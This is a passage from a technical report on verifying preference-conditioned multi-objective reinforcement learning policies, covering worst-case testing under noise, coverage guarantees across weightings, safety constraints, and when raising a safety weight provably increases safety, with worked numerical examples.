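Random error makes the lowest of many estimates too low on average. This bias grows with the number of weightings tested, so a more thorough search makes a sound policy look worse. Suppose 100 weightings are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The lowest estimate will be, on average, about 2.5 standard errors below the true value, compared with about 1.5 for 10 weightings and 3.2 for 1,000.

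For example, suppose the true safety return is 6 at all 100 weightings and the floor is 5. Returns from single episodes have a standard deviation of 4, and the tester runs 16 episodes at each weighting, so the standard error of each estimate is 4/√16 = 1. About 16 weightings will appear to fall below the floor, and the lowest estimate will be around 3.5.

The tester can correct for this by running new episodes at the worst candidates and discarding the old estimates. With 400 new episodes, the standard error falls to 0.2, and the estimate for a false alarm will almost always return to about 6. Retesting the ten worst candidates this way brings the total to 5,600 episodes, compared with 40,000 for running 400 at every weighting. The tester should retest more than the single worst candidate, because a weighting that truly breaks the floor may have scored higher by chance than a sound one. The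 lowest of the ten new estimates is still biased, by about 0.3 here, so the tester should report margins of error that allow for ten comparisons.

A tester can also reduce the noise in estimates of utility loss by running the policy and its reference on the same random events, such as the same traffic. If the two returns have a correlation of 0.8, their difference has a fifth of the variance it would have in independent runs, so the tester needs a fifth as many episodes. Hè and colleagues do this by running every algorithm under identical network conditions. In the problems Jiang and colleagues use, the outcome is deterministic once the policy's choices are fixed, so one run per weighting is enough.

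Papers often average results over several networks trained in the same way, but a user gets only one of them. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* attributes the damage in four of eight harmed settings mainly to individual runs that collapsed, rather than to a similar decline in every run. An average would make each network look mediocre, so the tester should search the specific network that will be used.

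### Searching weightings and environments together

A policy may fail only under a particular combination of weighting and environment. Suppose a truck drives badly only on icy roads and only when its safety weight is between 0.30 and 0.35. A search over weightings on dry roads would miss the failure, as would a search on icy roads at equal weights. J(w) dilutes the failure because it averages over everything that happens by chance, including the weather. To find the failure, the tester has to search over pairs of weighting and environment.

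With 20 environments, the 11-point grid grows to 220 pairs of weightings and environments, and the five-objective grid grows to 20,020. The number of random draws needed to find a failure depends on the share of pairs that fail, not on the total number of pairs, but that share shrinks when the failure occurs in only some environments. If 5% of the sampled environments are icy and the truck fails at 5% of the weightings in them, it fails in 0.25% of the pairs. A sample of 299 pairs would miss the failure 47% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes 1,197 draws.

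Tests of multi-objective policies in different environments usually report only totals. In *BEAVER*, Liu, Umenberger and Chen (2025) trained policies to heat and cool a simulated building while balancing comfort against energy costs, then changed the insulation or the climate without giving the policies this information as input. Their training method keeps a collection of policies instead of a single preference-conditioned one, but the same difficulty arises.

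Policies trained on one building achieved hypervolumes between 9.27 and 9.76, in units of ten million, at four of the five insulation settings and 8.49 at the fifth. When policies trained in a warm marine climate ran in a warm humid one, average utility fell by about 10%. Liu and colleagues do not report results for each weighting, so the decline could have affected all users equally or mainly those who wanted comfort.

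It is also unclear how much of the decline was avoidable. Liu and colleagues conclude that current methods generalize poorly across buildings. But training on a mixture of buildings raised the hypervolume in the worst insulation setting only from 8.49 to 8.59, so that building may be harder to control. A policy trained for each building would help settle the question by serving as a reference, as the standard algorithms do for network controllers.

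### Weightings that change mid-episode

Users can also change the weighting while the agent is running. De las Heras Molins and colleagues did this in their Tetris test, and the agent adapted after a short lag. However, their training method keeps the weighting fixed throughout each episode, so a change can put the agent in a situation it never encountered in training. For example, a truck that has been driving for speed may be close behind another vehicle when the user moves all the weight to safety. In training episodes with all the weight on safety from the start, the truck might never have gotten that close, so its network may not have learned to back off.

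Testing every fixed weighting cannot rule out this kind of failure. With 11 weightings and ten moments at which a change can occur, there are 1,100 ways to change the weighting once and 49,500 ways to change it twice. A tester could begin with switches between corners, which probably produce the most unfamiliar situations. The tester could also adapt the network search by letting a search agent choose the weighting at each step, with a limit on how often the weighting may change.

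The tester should judge the policy only on what happens after the switch. If the truck is already too close to stop, even a perfect policy would crash, and the fault lies in the earlier driving or in the decision to allow the switch at that moment. The tester should therefore compare the policy with the best policy for the new weighting, starting from the same situation. Hè and colleagues make this kind of comparison for Park by saving the simulator's state and running each standard algorithm from the saved copy.

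## Guarantees that cover every weighting

Tests show how a policy behaves only at the weightings someone tried. Even a large random sample only limits the share of weightings at which the policy could fail. To cover the untested weightings, a verifier needs a proof that the policy cannot do much worse there. Such proofs exist for a fixed list of policies, for policies that change smoothly with the weighting, and for exact planners with enough data. An ordinary trained network meets none of these conditions, but engineers can restrict how they use it so that some of the proofs apply.

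### A few solved weightings can bound the loss everywhere

The scalarized return of a fixed policy is a straight line when plotted against w, and the best achievable return, V(w), is convex. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that V(w) is also piecewise linear in a finite decision process.

This shape puts two limits on V(w). It cannot be lower than the best scalarized return among the policies already found. Between two weightings where the engineer knows V exactly, V(w) cannot be higher than the straight line joining those two values. The gap between these limits is the most a user could lose by choosing from the policies found so far.

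Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek use this gap to decide which weighting to solve next. Their method, optimistic linear support, appears in *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-Objective Coordination* (2015):

1. Find the best policy at each corner, where one objective has all the weight.
2. Find the switch points, where the best policy on the list changes.
3. Calculate the possible loss at each switch point and solve the one where it is largest.
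4. Add any new policy to the list and repeat until the possible loss is zero or small enough to accept.

The literature calls the switch points "corner weights", although they need not be near the corners of the weight range. This is how the method works on the four-policy example:

| Weighting solved | Policy found | Largest possible loss left | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | A and D | 5 | w = 0.5 |
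| 0.5 | B | 4/3 | w = 2/3 |
| 2/3 | C | 1 | w = 0.25 |
| 0.25 | nothing new | 0.4 | w = 0.8 |
| 0.8 | nothing new | 2/7 | w = 4/7 |
| 4/7 | nothing new | 0 | |

After the first two solves, A and D both score 5 at w = 0.5. V equals 10 at both ends of the range, so it could be as high as 10 in the middle, which leaves a possible loss of 5. Solving at 0.5 finds B, which scores 7. The list now switches from A to B at 0.25 and from B to D at 2/3. At 2/3, B and D score 6.67, while the line from V(0.5) = 7 to V(1) = 10 passes through 8, so users could be missing up to 4/3. Solving there finds C, which scores 7.33, so the actual shortfall was 2/3. The last three solves find no new policies, which proves that the list is complete. An engineer willing to accept a loss of 1 could have stopped after four solves.

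Cheng proved in 1988 that checking only the switch points is enough. Between two neighboring switch points, one policy on the list is best, and its scalarized return is a straight line. V(w) is convex, so the gap between V(w) and that line is also convex and is largest at one end of the interval.

The method needs a solver that finds the true optimum for a single weighting. With such a solver and finitely many states and actions, the method always finishes. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* proves this for a related algorithm, using the fact that only finitely many deterministic policies exist.

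An approximate solver also works if its error has a known limit. If each solution is within 0.2 of the optimum, every possible loss in the table rises by at most 0.2. *Bounded Approximations for Linear Multi-Objective Planning Under Uncertainty* (Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues, 2014) extends optimistic linear support to approximate planners in this way. *Point-Based Planning for Multi-Objective POMDPs* (Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek) obtains a bounded approximation for all weightings when the agent cannot fully observe its surroundings.

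Deep reinforcement learning has no known error bound of this kind. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combines optimistic linear support with deep Q-learning and acknowledges that nobody can give upper bounds on approximation quality. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses a deep version of optimistic linear support and ranks switch points by their distance from an assumed upper bound. This ranking gives a sensible training order but does not prove anything about the remaining loss.

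### Certifying a list of policies

A safety floor is easier to certify than a limit on utility loss because it does not depend on V(w). If every user gets one of four fixed policies, the verifier only has to measure four safety returns. In the example, these are 0, 6, 9 and 10, so A violates a floor of 5. Removing A guarantees a safety return of at least 6 at every weighting, but a user who wants only speed loses 2 units of utility.

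The measurements are noisy, but the weights sum to one, so if every entry of every return vector is within 0.55 of its true value, the scalarized return at every weighting is too. If single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 4, as in the earlier retesting example, 400 episodes per policy give a margin of about 0.55 at 95% confidence, even after allowing for eight estimates. With that margin, B's safety return is at least 5.45, which meets the floor. The whole test takes 1,600 episodes, compared with 40,000 for running 400 episodes at each of 100 weightings.

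None of this certifies a network that takes the weighting as an input. Its return vector J(w) can change whenever w changes, so w·J(w) need not be a straight line, and results at two weightings do not limit what happens between them. For example, the policy with the hidden fault acts optimally at all seven weightings in the table above, but it follows E between 0.91 and 0.99, where users lose up to 7.9.

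An engineer can still build a certified list of policies from a trained network. Fixing the network's preference input at a value such as 0.5 turns it into an ordinary policy with one return vector, J. The engineer does this for several values, measures each return vector, and adds a rule that gives a user with weights w the fixed policy with the highest w·J.

This rule also repairs some faults. The original faulty policy follows E at w = 1, so freezing it at 0, 0.5, 2/3 and 1 produces A, B, C and E. A user who wants only safety would then get C, with a safety return of 9 instead of 2. With exact returns, the rule prevents inversions in two-objective tasks (see "When a higher safety weight must give more safety").

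The main disadvantage of a list is its length. Roijers and colleagues measured how many return vectors they needed in random problems where 25 agents each chose between two actions:

| Objectives | No loss allowed | Up to 1% loss | Up to 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 68.8 | 41.0 | 34.8 |
| 4 | 295.1 | 242.6 | 221.7 |

Accepting a small loss shortens the list much more with two objectives than with four. In two-objective problems with 110 agents, allowing a 1% loss cut the list from 44.5 return vectors to 5.5 and the computing time from 71 seconds to 1.3. With four objectives, even a 10% loss removed only a quarter of the list.

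Proving that a list is complete takes more work than finding the policies. With three objectives, there are about twice as many switch points as policies, so a list of 69 policies takes roughly 200 solves. If each solve is a separate training run, the proof may take more work than it saves the engineer on testing.

Like any test of fixed weightings, a certified list also doesn't cover users who change the weighting mid-episode.

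### Policies that change smoothly

Suppose a verifier can prove that the safety return changes by at most L per unit of safety weight. On a two-objective grid with spacing h, every weighting is within h/2 of a tested one, so

lowest safety return anywhere ≥ lowest on the grid − L × h/2

With L = 20, a spacing of 0.05 and a lowest tested return of 6, the safety return is at least 5.5 everywhere.

L has to come from a proof, because an estimate from tests can be badly wrong. On the 11-point grid, the safety return of the policy with the hidden fault changes by at most 6 between neighboring points, which gives an estimate of L = 60. With that estimate, the formula would put the safety return at 7 or more everywhere between the grid points 0.9 and 1, but inside the fault it is 2.

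Engineers may be able to limit how quickly a network's action probabilities change with the weighting, but small changes can add up over an episode. Suppose safety rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so the safety return ranges from 0 to 100. If a change in weighting moves one percentage point of probability to different actions in every state, the standard bound allows the return to change by as much as 100, its entire range.

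For policies that are exactly optimal under linear weightings, L may not exist. In the four-policy example, the safety return jumps from 0 to 6 at w = 0.25. The scalarized return of the optimal policy still changes gradually, because A and B have the same scalarized return at that weighting.

An engineer can round each requested safety weight to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before it reaches the network. The network then receives only 11 different weights, and the tester can evaluate its behavior at all of them. In the example, V(w) and the scalarized return of any fixed policy each change by at most 10 per unit of weight. Rounding moves the weight by at most 0.05, which changes each of them by at most 0.5, so if the network is optimal at the 11 points, no user loses more than 1. The hidden fault never appears, because no weight between 0.9 and 1 reaches the network.

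**An entropy bonus smooths the jumps.** CAPQL's reward for varied actions is a bonus of this kind. If an agent made a single choice among A, B, C and D, the bonus would lead it to choose each policy with a probability proportional to

exp( w·J / α )

where α sets the size of the bonus. Near w = 0.25, the agent gradually shifts from A to B instead of switching at once. With α = 0.5, its safety return rises there by about 25 per unit of weight. Halving α roughly doubles that slope.

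The bonus sometimes makes the agent choose worse policies. In the example, the largest utility loss at α = 0.5 is about 0.23, and at α = 2 a user who wants only speed loses 0.77. Kubo and colleagues found that, on a small problem with four states and two actions, CAPQL reached compromises that the linear rule missed, but with a bias that depended on α.

**A smooth Tchebycheff rule replaces the weighted sum.** Kubo and colleagues measure how far each return falls short of an ideal point I that no policy can exceed. For two objectives, the agent maximizes

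u = −τ log( exp[(1 − w)(I₁ − J₁)/τ] + exp[w(I₂ − J₂)/τ] )

where J₁ is speed, J₂ is safety and τ controls the smoothing. When τ is close to zero, this amounts to making the larger of the two weighted shortfalls as small as possible. With an ideal point of (11, 11) and w = 0.25, the best choice is to follow A a third of the time and B the rest. That returns (8.67, 4), and both weighted shortfalls are 1.75.

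The table compares the safety returns under the three rules. The entropy column uses α = 0.5, and the Tchebycheff column uses the limit as τ approaches zero.

| Safety weight | Linear rule | With entropy bonus | Tchebycheff rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 0 or 6 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Under the Tchebycheff rule, the weights no longer set a fixed exchange rate between speed and safety. A user who wants one loses up to 0.25 in this example.

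The proof of continuity also gives an upper bound on L, but a very loose one. The bound applies only when every weight is at least some minimum δ, and it grows in proportion to 1/δ². For the four-policy example with δ = 0.05 and the same ideal point, the smallest bound the formula gives for any τ is about 21,000. With that bound, a grid would need roughly 14,000 points to hold the safety return within one unit between them. In the unsmoothed version above, the steepest slope is only about 31. The theorem therefore shows that the optimal returns vary continuously, but it helps little in choosing a grid. It also excludes the exact corners, and reducing δ to get closer to them makes the bound even looser.

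These results describe exact solutions for finite problems. Kubo and colleagues also train neural networks with a version of their rule, but they do not analyze whether the continuity result holds for the networks. Continuity also does not make a policy good, since a policy can get worse gradually. Although CAPQL has the entropy bonus, it was among the algorithms that lost utility after relabeling in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

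### Enough data for every weighting at once

A planner can also cover the whole range by learning the environment accurately enough. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, calculates how much data this takes. The paper makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states S and actions A, and its transition probabilities stay the same over time.
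- The learner knows all m reward functions, which take values between 0 and 1, but not the transition probabilities.
- A simulator lets the learner try any action in any state and see the next state.
- Users combine the rewards with linear weightings.

The learner tries every action in every state equally often and uses the results to estimate the transition probabilities. When a user supplies a weighting, the learner finds an optimal policy for the estimated environment without collecting more data. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the chance of failure, the policies it finds are within ε of the true optimum for every weighting and every starting state.

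With probability 1 − δ, Wang's guarantee holds for all weightings at once. A weaker guarantee would give each weighting a separate 99% chance of success. If 1,000 weightings each had an independent 1% chance of failing, almost every dataset would produce some failures, with about ten on average. Wang's guarantee still holds if a user looks at the results and then picks the weighting that seems most likely to fail.

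Because the guarantee holds from every starting state, it still applies if the user changes the weights mid-episode. From that point on, the new policy is within ε of the best one.

Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of simulator queries needed is

S × A × H³ / ε² × min( S, log(em) )

where H = 1/(1 − γ) and e is about 2.718. Wang also proves that no method using such a simulator can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

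The number of objectives has little effect. Going from 2 objectives to 100 multiplies the formula's value by about 3.3, while earlier bounds, which grew in proportion to the number of objectives, would have risen fiftyfold. This is because a plain average of a limited number of the reward functions, with repeats allowed, can approximate any weighted mix of them. That number depends on the accuracy required and the size of the environment, but not on the number of objectives. The learner can therefore replace infinitely many weightings with a finite set, and the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the set's size.

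The amount of data is still very large. Suppose there are 1,000 states, 5 actions, 5 objectives and a discount factor of 0.99, so returns range from 0 to 100. For ε = 1, the formula gives about 13 billion queries, but the number that the theorem explicitly proves sufficient at 95% confidence is about 8 × 10¹⁹. Proofs like this usually use generous constants, so a planner might need far fewer queries in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

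The result applies to a planner that solves the estimated environment exactly for each request, not to a network trained on the same data. It bounds only utility loss, so a policy that meets the bound can be unsafe where users give safety little weight.

### Safety limits that do not depend on the weights

Engineers can also set a minimum for safety, as Li and colleagues do, so that users cannot trade it away by changing the weights. The convexity argument still works, because the best return is still the highest of a set of straight lines, now one for each permitted policy. In the four-policy example with a floor of 5, optimistic linear support would replace A with the mixture of A and B from the first section, which returns (8.33, 5). The policy chosen at every weighting then meets the floor, though only on average.

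Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a single preference-conditioned network under such limits. Their method, CoMOGA, repeats these steps:

1. Draw a weighting from past experience and estimate the returns and safety costs the network produces with it.
2. If the costs are within their limits, find the smallest change to the network that improves every objective in proportion to its weight and keeps the costs within the limits.
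3. If a cost exceeds its limit, ignore the objectives and reduce the cost.
4. After doing this for several weightings, train the shared network to imitate all the improved policies.

They prove that a slightly modified version of steps 2 and 3 converges to a policy that meets the limits and that no other permitted policy dominates. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, at least one policy that meets the limits with room to spare, and a single fixed weighting. It does not cover step 4, which produces the network that users get. That step minimizes the average difference from the improved policies, so the difference can be large at a few weightings even when the average is small.

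In the experiments, CoMOGA met every limit on walking robots and on simulated robots that had to reach goals without hitting obstacles. Two competing methods, LP3 and PD-MORL, broke a limit in at least one of the goal-reaching tasks. The published results are averages over five training runs and do not give the highest cost at any single weighting. They support the claim that CoMOGA controls costs overall, but not that it does so at every weighting.

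The limits may also narrow the range of available trade-offs. Kim and colleagues note that their method rejects any update that makes an objective worse, so the final policies may cover only a small part of the front.

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) use a similar approach in *Safe and Balanced*. When their agent exceeds a cost limit, the next update only reduces that cost. They prove convergence and a bound on violations for finite problems, but each run produces one policy rather than a network that takes weightings as input. An engineer could run the method at several weightings and deploy the resulting policies as a list. The verifier would then only have to measure the costs of those policies.

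Replacing a safety limit with a fixed safety weight is less reliable. In *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the fact that a problem with a safety limit has an equivalent weighted form, which penalizes the agent in proportion to the quantity being limited. They estimate suitable weights from a few examples of safe behavior.

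In the four-policy example, the weight that corresponds to a floor of 5 is exactly w = 0.25, where A and B are tied. An agent that maximizes the weighted return could choose A and get a safety return of 0. Slightly more weight on safety would make it choose B and get 6. Lin and colleagues deliberately use cautious weights, which they say reduce possible violations. Any extra weight on safety is enough in the example, but a trained network may respond to it differently.

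A filter on actions can give a stronger guarantee, because the weighting affects the environment only through the agent's actions. If engineers can prove that the filter always leaves at least one permitted action and that no permitted action leads to a certain kind of accident, that accident cannot happen at any weighting, even if the user changes the weights mid-episode or the network is badly trained. The guarantee also applies to every episode rather than to an average. The lane-change filter on Pathare and colleagues' truck works this way, but it cannot stop the truck from driving too close to the vehicle ahead in its own lane, so that behavior still needs testing across the weight range.

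## When a higher safety weight must give more safety

A policy can meet a safety floor and a limit on utility loss and still give users less safety when they ask for more. A short proof rules this out for a policy that is exactly optimal at every weighting, provided the other weights shrink in the right way. Trained networks are rarely optimal, and some training methods add terms the proof does not allow for.

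### Adding two inequalities

Take two weightings, w and w′, and let J(w) and J(w′) be the returns of a policy that is optimal at both. Neither user would do better with the behavior the other one gets:

w·J(w) ≥ w·J(w′)

w′·J(w′) ≥ w′·J(w)

Adding the two and collecting terms gives

(w′ − w)·(J(w′) − J(w)) ≥ 0

In the four-policy example, raising the safety weight from 0.2 to 0.3 moves the optimum from A to B. The speed weight falls by 0.1 and speed falls by 2, while the safety weight rises by 0.1 and safety rises by 6. Multiplying each change in weight by the change in its objective and adding the products gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

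With two objectives, the inequality only means that the change in safety is at least as large as the change in speed. Safety could still fall if speed fell just as far. To rule that out, the proof needs one more fact, which Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, state as a lemma: multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. Dividing both weights by the speed weight turns the scalarized return into

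speed + a × safety, where a = w / (1 − w)

Speed now has a weight of 1 at both weightings, so only a differs. The inequality becomes (a′ − a) × (change in safety) ≥ 0, so safety cannot fall when its weight rises. The division is impossible at w = 1, but the optimal policy at that weighting has the highest safety return available.

With more than two objectives, the same proof works if the other weights stay in fixed proportion to one another, because their weighted sum then acts as a single objective. A path through the weight range is admissible if the safety weight rises along it and the other weights keep their proportions. For example, an admissible path could take the weights for (safety, speed, energy) from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with speed always weighted three times as heavily as energy. With two objectives, every increase in the safety weight is admissible.

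*Trade-off Invariance Principle for minimizers of regularized functionals* (Fornasier, Klemenc and Scagliotti, 2024) proves the theorem for any set of options, without assuming that the set is convex or that the returns vary smoothly. The theorem therefore holds for fronts with hollows and for agents that cannot choose at random. It also holds in any units, because changing the scale does not change which of two safety returns is higher.

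The theorem requires the same policies to be available at both weightings. A safety floor or an action filter that applies at every weighting meets this requirement because it removes the same policies for everyone. The theorem might not hold if engineers relaxed the filter for users with a high safety weight.

Ties don't create inversions either. A and B are equally good at w = 0.25, so an optimal policy may return a safety of 0 or 6 there, but it returns 0 at every lower weight and at least 6 at every higher one. Fornasier and colleagues show that with two objectives, optimal policies can differ in their returns at only countably many weightings. Klemenc and Scagliotti extend this to more objectives, where such weightings may form lines or surfaces but have zero volume within the full range.

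### The law of supply

Economists know the same result as the law of supply. In the University of Wisconsin's *Lecture 1*, a firm chooses a production plan, which lists how much of each good it makes, with inputs counted as negative. For example, one plan uses 200 tons of steel and 10,000 hours of labor to make 100 cars. The firm picks the feasible plan with the highest profit, the sum of each quantity times its price. Prices correspond to the weights, and the plan corresponds to the return vector. Adding the same two inequalities shows that if one price rises and the rest stay the same, the firm makes at least as much of that good as before, or uses no more of it if it is an input.

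The proof for weightings needs the extra rescaling step because the weights must sum to one, so raising one means lowering another, whereas a single price can rise on its own. The lecture also notes that the result can fail for consumers, because a higher price reduces what they can afford and so changes their set of options, while a firm's technology stays the same.

In convex analysis, the result follows from the bowl shape of V. Pourbabaee (2021), in *Lecture Notes for Theory of Value*, shows that the best plan at any set of prices gives the slope of the maximum profit, which is a convex function of the prices. In the four-policy example, with the speed weight held at 1, the best achievable score is the highest of four lines:

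10, 8 + 6a, 4 + 9a, 10a

Their slopes are 0, 6, 9 and 10, which are the safety returns of A, B, C and D. The slope of a convex curve never decreases from left to right, so the safety return never decreases as the safety weight rises.

### Which objective gives up the weight

Suppose there are three objectives and two policies, with returns listed as (safety, speed, energy):

| Weighting | X = (5, 10, 0) scores | Y = (3, 0, 10) scores | Safety of the better policy |
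|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 7.0 | 2.6 | 5 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | 2.5 | 6.9 | 3 |

The safety weight rises from 0.2 to 0.3, but an optimal policy switches from X to Y and safety falls from 5 to 3. The basic inequality still holds because the other two objectives contribute 9 and safety contributes −0.2, for a total of 8.8.

Safety falls because the balance between speed and energy shifts. If the user had raised the safety weight to 0.3 and kept the speed and energy weights at three to one, X would have remained the best policy. On the admissible path through the second weighting, where energy counts six times as much as speed, Y is best at low safety weights and X is best above about 0.78, so safety rises from 3 to 5.

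Taking all the extra weight from one objective can also cause an inversion. Suppose the energy weight stays at 0.3 and the safety weight rises from 0.45 to 0.55, with the extra 0.1 taken from speed. Before the change, X scores 4.75 and Y scores 4.35. Afterward, X scores 4.25 and Y scores 4.65, so the choice switches to Y and safety again falls from 5 to 3. This happens because energy's weight grew relative to speed's, and Y is much better on energy.

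Whether the theorem applies therefore depends partly on the design of the controls. If a user moves one of three sliders and the software rescales all three to sum to one, the other two keep their proportions and the path is admissible. The theorem no longer applies if the software takes the extra weight from only one of the other sliders, or if the user moves two sliders at once.

*An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben, 2023) proves that with two objectives, raising one's weight never worsens its cost, and gives a counterexample with three. In the counterexample, three non-negative amounts must sum to one, and each objective's cost is the square of its own amount. When the weights change from (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) to (0.16, 0.34, 0.50), the first objective's weight rises, but its cost worsens from 0.22 to 0.31. This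 happens because the second objective's weight more than triples, so the optimum lowers the second amount and raises the first. Had the second and third weights kept their ratio of one to eight, the first cost would have improved to about 0.12.

The example also shows that, with three objectives, testers cannot assume that safety inside a triangle of weightings is as good as at its corners, even if the policy is optimal. The weighting (0.16, 0.34, 0.50) lies inside a triangle formed by three other weightings. The first cost is 0.22, 0.20 and 0.11 at the corners, but 0.31 at the weighting inside. With two objectives this cannot happen to an optimal policy, because its safety return at any weighting lies between its returns at a lower and a higher safety weight.

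Some published responsiveness scores do not compare weightings along admissible paths. Jiang and colleagues fill in the other weights at random when computing their ordering score, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues correlate weights with returns over 30 weightings spread across the whole range. With three or more objectives, an optimal policy could get an imperfect score on either measure.

### Almost optimal is not enough

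Suppose the policy's utility loss is at most e at both weightings. Each of the two original inequalities may then fail by up to e, and their sum becomes

(w′ − w)·(J(w′) − J(w)) ≥ −2e

If the safety weight alone rises by s, safety may fall by as much as 2e/s. Fornasier and colleagues use the same step to extend their result to approximate solutions. The bound gets weaker as the change in weight gets smaller. For e = 0.1:

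| Rise in safety weight | Largest possible fall in safety |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 10 |

In the four-policy example, a fall of 10 is the entire range of the safety return.

When the weights sum to one and the path is admissible, rescaling gives a somewhat tighter limit:

largest fall = e × (2 − w − w′) / (w′ − w)

where w and w′ are now the two safety weights. Falls this large can happen. Suppose a policy follows B at w = 0.24, where A is best, and A at w = 0.26, where B is best. Each user loses only 0.08, about 1% of the best achievable return, but raising the weight by 0.02 lowers safety from 6 to 0. The formula gives 0.08 × 1.5 / 0.02, which is exactly 6. If the same mistake occurred at 0.249 and 0.251, safety would fall just as far and each user would lose only 0.008.

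In this example, therefore, no nonzero limit on utility loss can rule out an inversion of 6. Large inversions with little utility loss are most likely at the switch points, where two policies with very different safety returns score almost the same. Accurate planners can also produce large inversions. If Wang's planner comes within 1 of the optimum in a task with returns from 0 to 100, raising the safety weight by 0.1 could still lower safety by up to nearly 20.

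A limit on utility loss gives a tighter bound on safety loss when the safety weight rises by a larger amount. If a verifier has shown that no user loses more than 0.1 in utility, raising the safety weight by at least 0.2 along an admissible path can reduce safety by at most 1 unit.

**A fixed list of policies avoids most of the problem.** The rule from the previous section gives each user the policy on the list with the highest w·J. This policy is optimal within the list, so the theorem applies even if better policies exist elsewhere. With exact returns, safety never falls along an admissible path. If the returns are estimates, the rule is still optimal for those estimates, so estimated safety never falls. True safety can fall, however small the change in weight, but by at most 1.1 if every estimate is within 0.55 of the true value. These guarantees don't extend to a network, because it can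 make a different error at every weighting.

**An inversion on an admissible path proves that the policy is not optimal.** Turning the formula around, if safety falls by d between safety weights w and w′, the policy's utility loss at one of them or both is at least

d × (w′ − w) / (2 − w − w′)

The faulty policy follows D at a safety weight of 0.9 and E at 1, so safety falls by 8. The formula gives 8 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 8, which is the policy's true loss at w = 1. A tester can calculate this without having a reference policy or knowing V(w). But the result may greatly understate the loss, and a policy with no inversions can still be poor, like the one that always follows C.

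### A penalty outside the weights

Engineers who fine-tune language models usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model before fine-tuning. They typically measure the distance with KL divergence, which D³PO also uses. The penalty's strength is fixed and is not part of the weighting, so the theorem can fail even with two objectives and an exactly optimal model.

Suppose the reference model gives one of two responses with equal probability. The safe response scores 1 on safety and 3 on helpfulness, and the other scores 0 on both. Let w be the safety weight and p the chance that the trained model gives the safe response. The weighted reward for that response is

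m = w × 1 + (1 − w) × 3 = 3 − 2w

With a penalty of size 1, training maximizes

p × m − [ p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p)) ]

The term in square brackets is the KL distance from the reference. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives m = log(p / (1 − p)), and therefore

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

| Safety weight | Reward for the safe response, m | Chance of the safe response |
|---|---|---|
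| 0 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

The expected safety score equals p, so it falls as the safety weight rises. A user who cares only about safety gets a lower score than one who cares only about helpfulness. Without the penalty, the model would always give the safe response, at every weighting.

Both objectives favor the safe response, but helpfulness favors it three times as strongly. Moving weight from helpfulness to safety therefore reduces the total reward for choosing the safe response, while the penalty for departing from the reference stays the same.

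The basic inequality still holds, because the penalties cancel when the two inequalities are added. But it guarantees only that safety minus helpfulness does not fall as w rises, and here safety falls by 0.15 between w = 0.5 and w = 1 while helpfulness falls by 0.45. The rescaling step fails, because multiplying both weights by a constant now changes the optimum. For example, doubling both weights at w = 0.5 without doubling the penalty would raise m to 4 and p to 0.98. In effect, the penalty is a third objective with a fixed weight of 1. The weights on safety, helpfulness and closeness to the reference go from (0.5, 0.5, 1) to (1, 0, 1), which is not an admissible path.

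More generally, with two objectives and a penalty of size β, the optimal model's expected safety changes with the safety weight at the rate

( Var(safety) − Cov(safety, helpfulness) ) / β

The variance and covariance are computed over the model's own responses at that weighting. Safety falls when the covariance is larger than the variance, which requires safer responses to also be more helpful. In the example, the covariance is three times the variance. If safer responses are less helpful, as when a model refuses a request, the covariance is negative and raising the safety weight increases safety.

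Engineers can restore the guarantee by raising the safety weight while holding the helpfulness weight fixed. If the helpfulness weight stays at 0.5 and the safety weight goes from 0.5 to 1, m rises from 2 to 2.5 and p from 0.88 to 0.92. The weights then sum to 1.5, so the model has to accept weights that don't sum to one. Engineers could instead keep the sum at one and shrink the penalty in proportion to the helpfulness weight, but the penalty would then vanish at w = 1, and nothing would keep the model close to the reference.

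A KL penalty and an entropy bonus differ only by a constant when the reference gives every option the same probability, as it does here. CAPQL's entropy bonus could therefore produce the same inversion outside language models.

### Average safety, as the reward measures it

Even when the theorem applies, it covers only the safety return, which is an average over episodes. C's safety return of 9 could come from scoring 10 in 99% of episodes and −90 in the rest, while B scores 6 every time. A user who raised the safety weight from 0.5 to 0.6 would then move from B to C, which would raise average safety by 3 but introduce a 1% chance of a disastrous episode.

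If rare disasters are the main concern, engineers can set the safety reward to −1 for an episode that contains a disaster and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the safety return is then minus the probability of disaster. For an optimal policy, that probability cannot rise along an admissible path. The proof also works for other measures of risk, such as the average over the worst tenth of episodes, but only if the policy is optimal for a weighted sum that includes that measure instead of the ordinary safety return.

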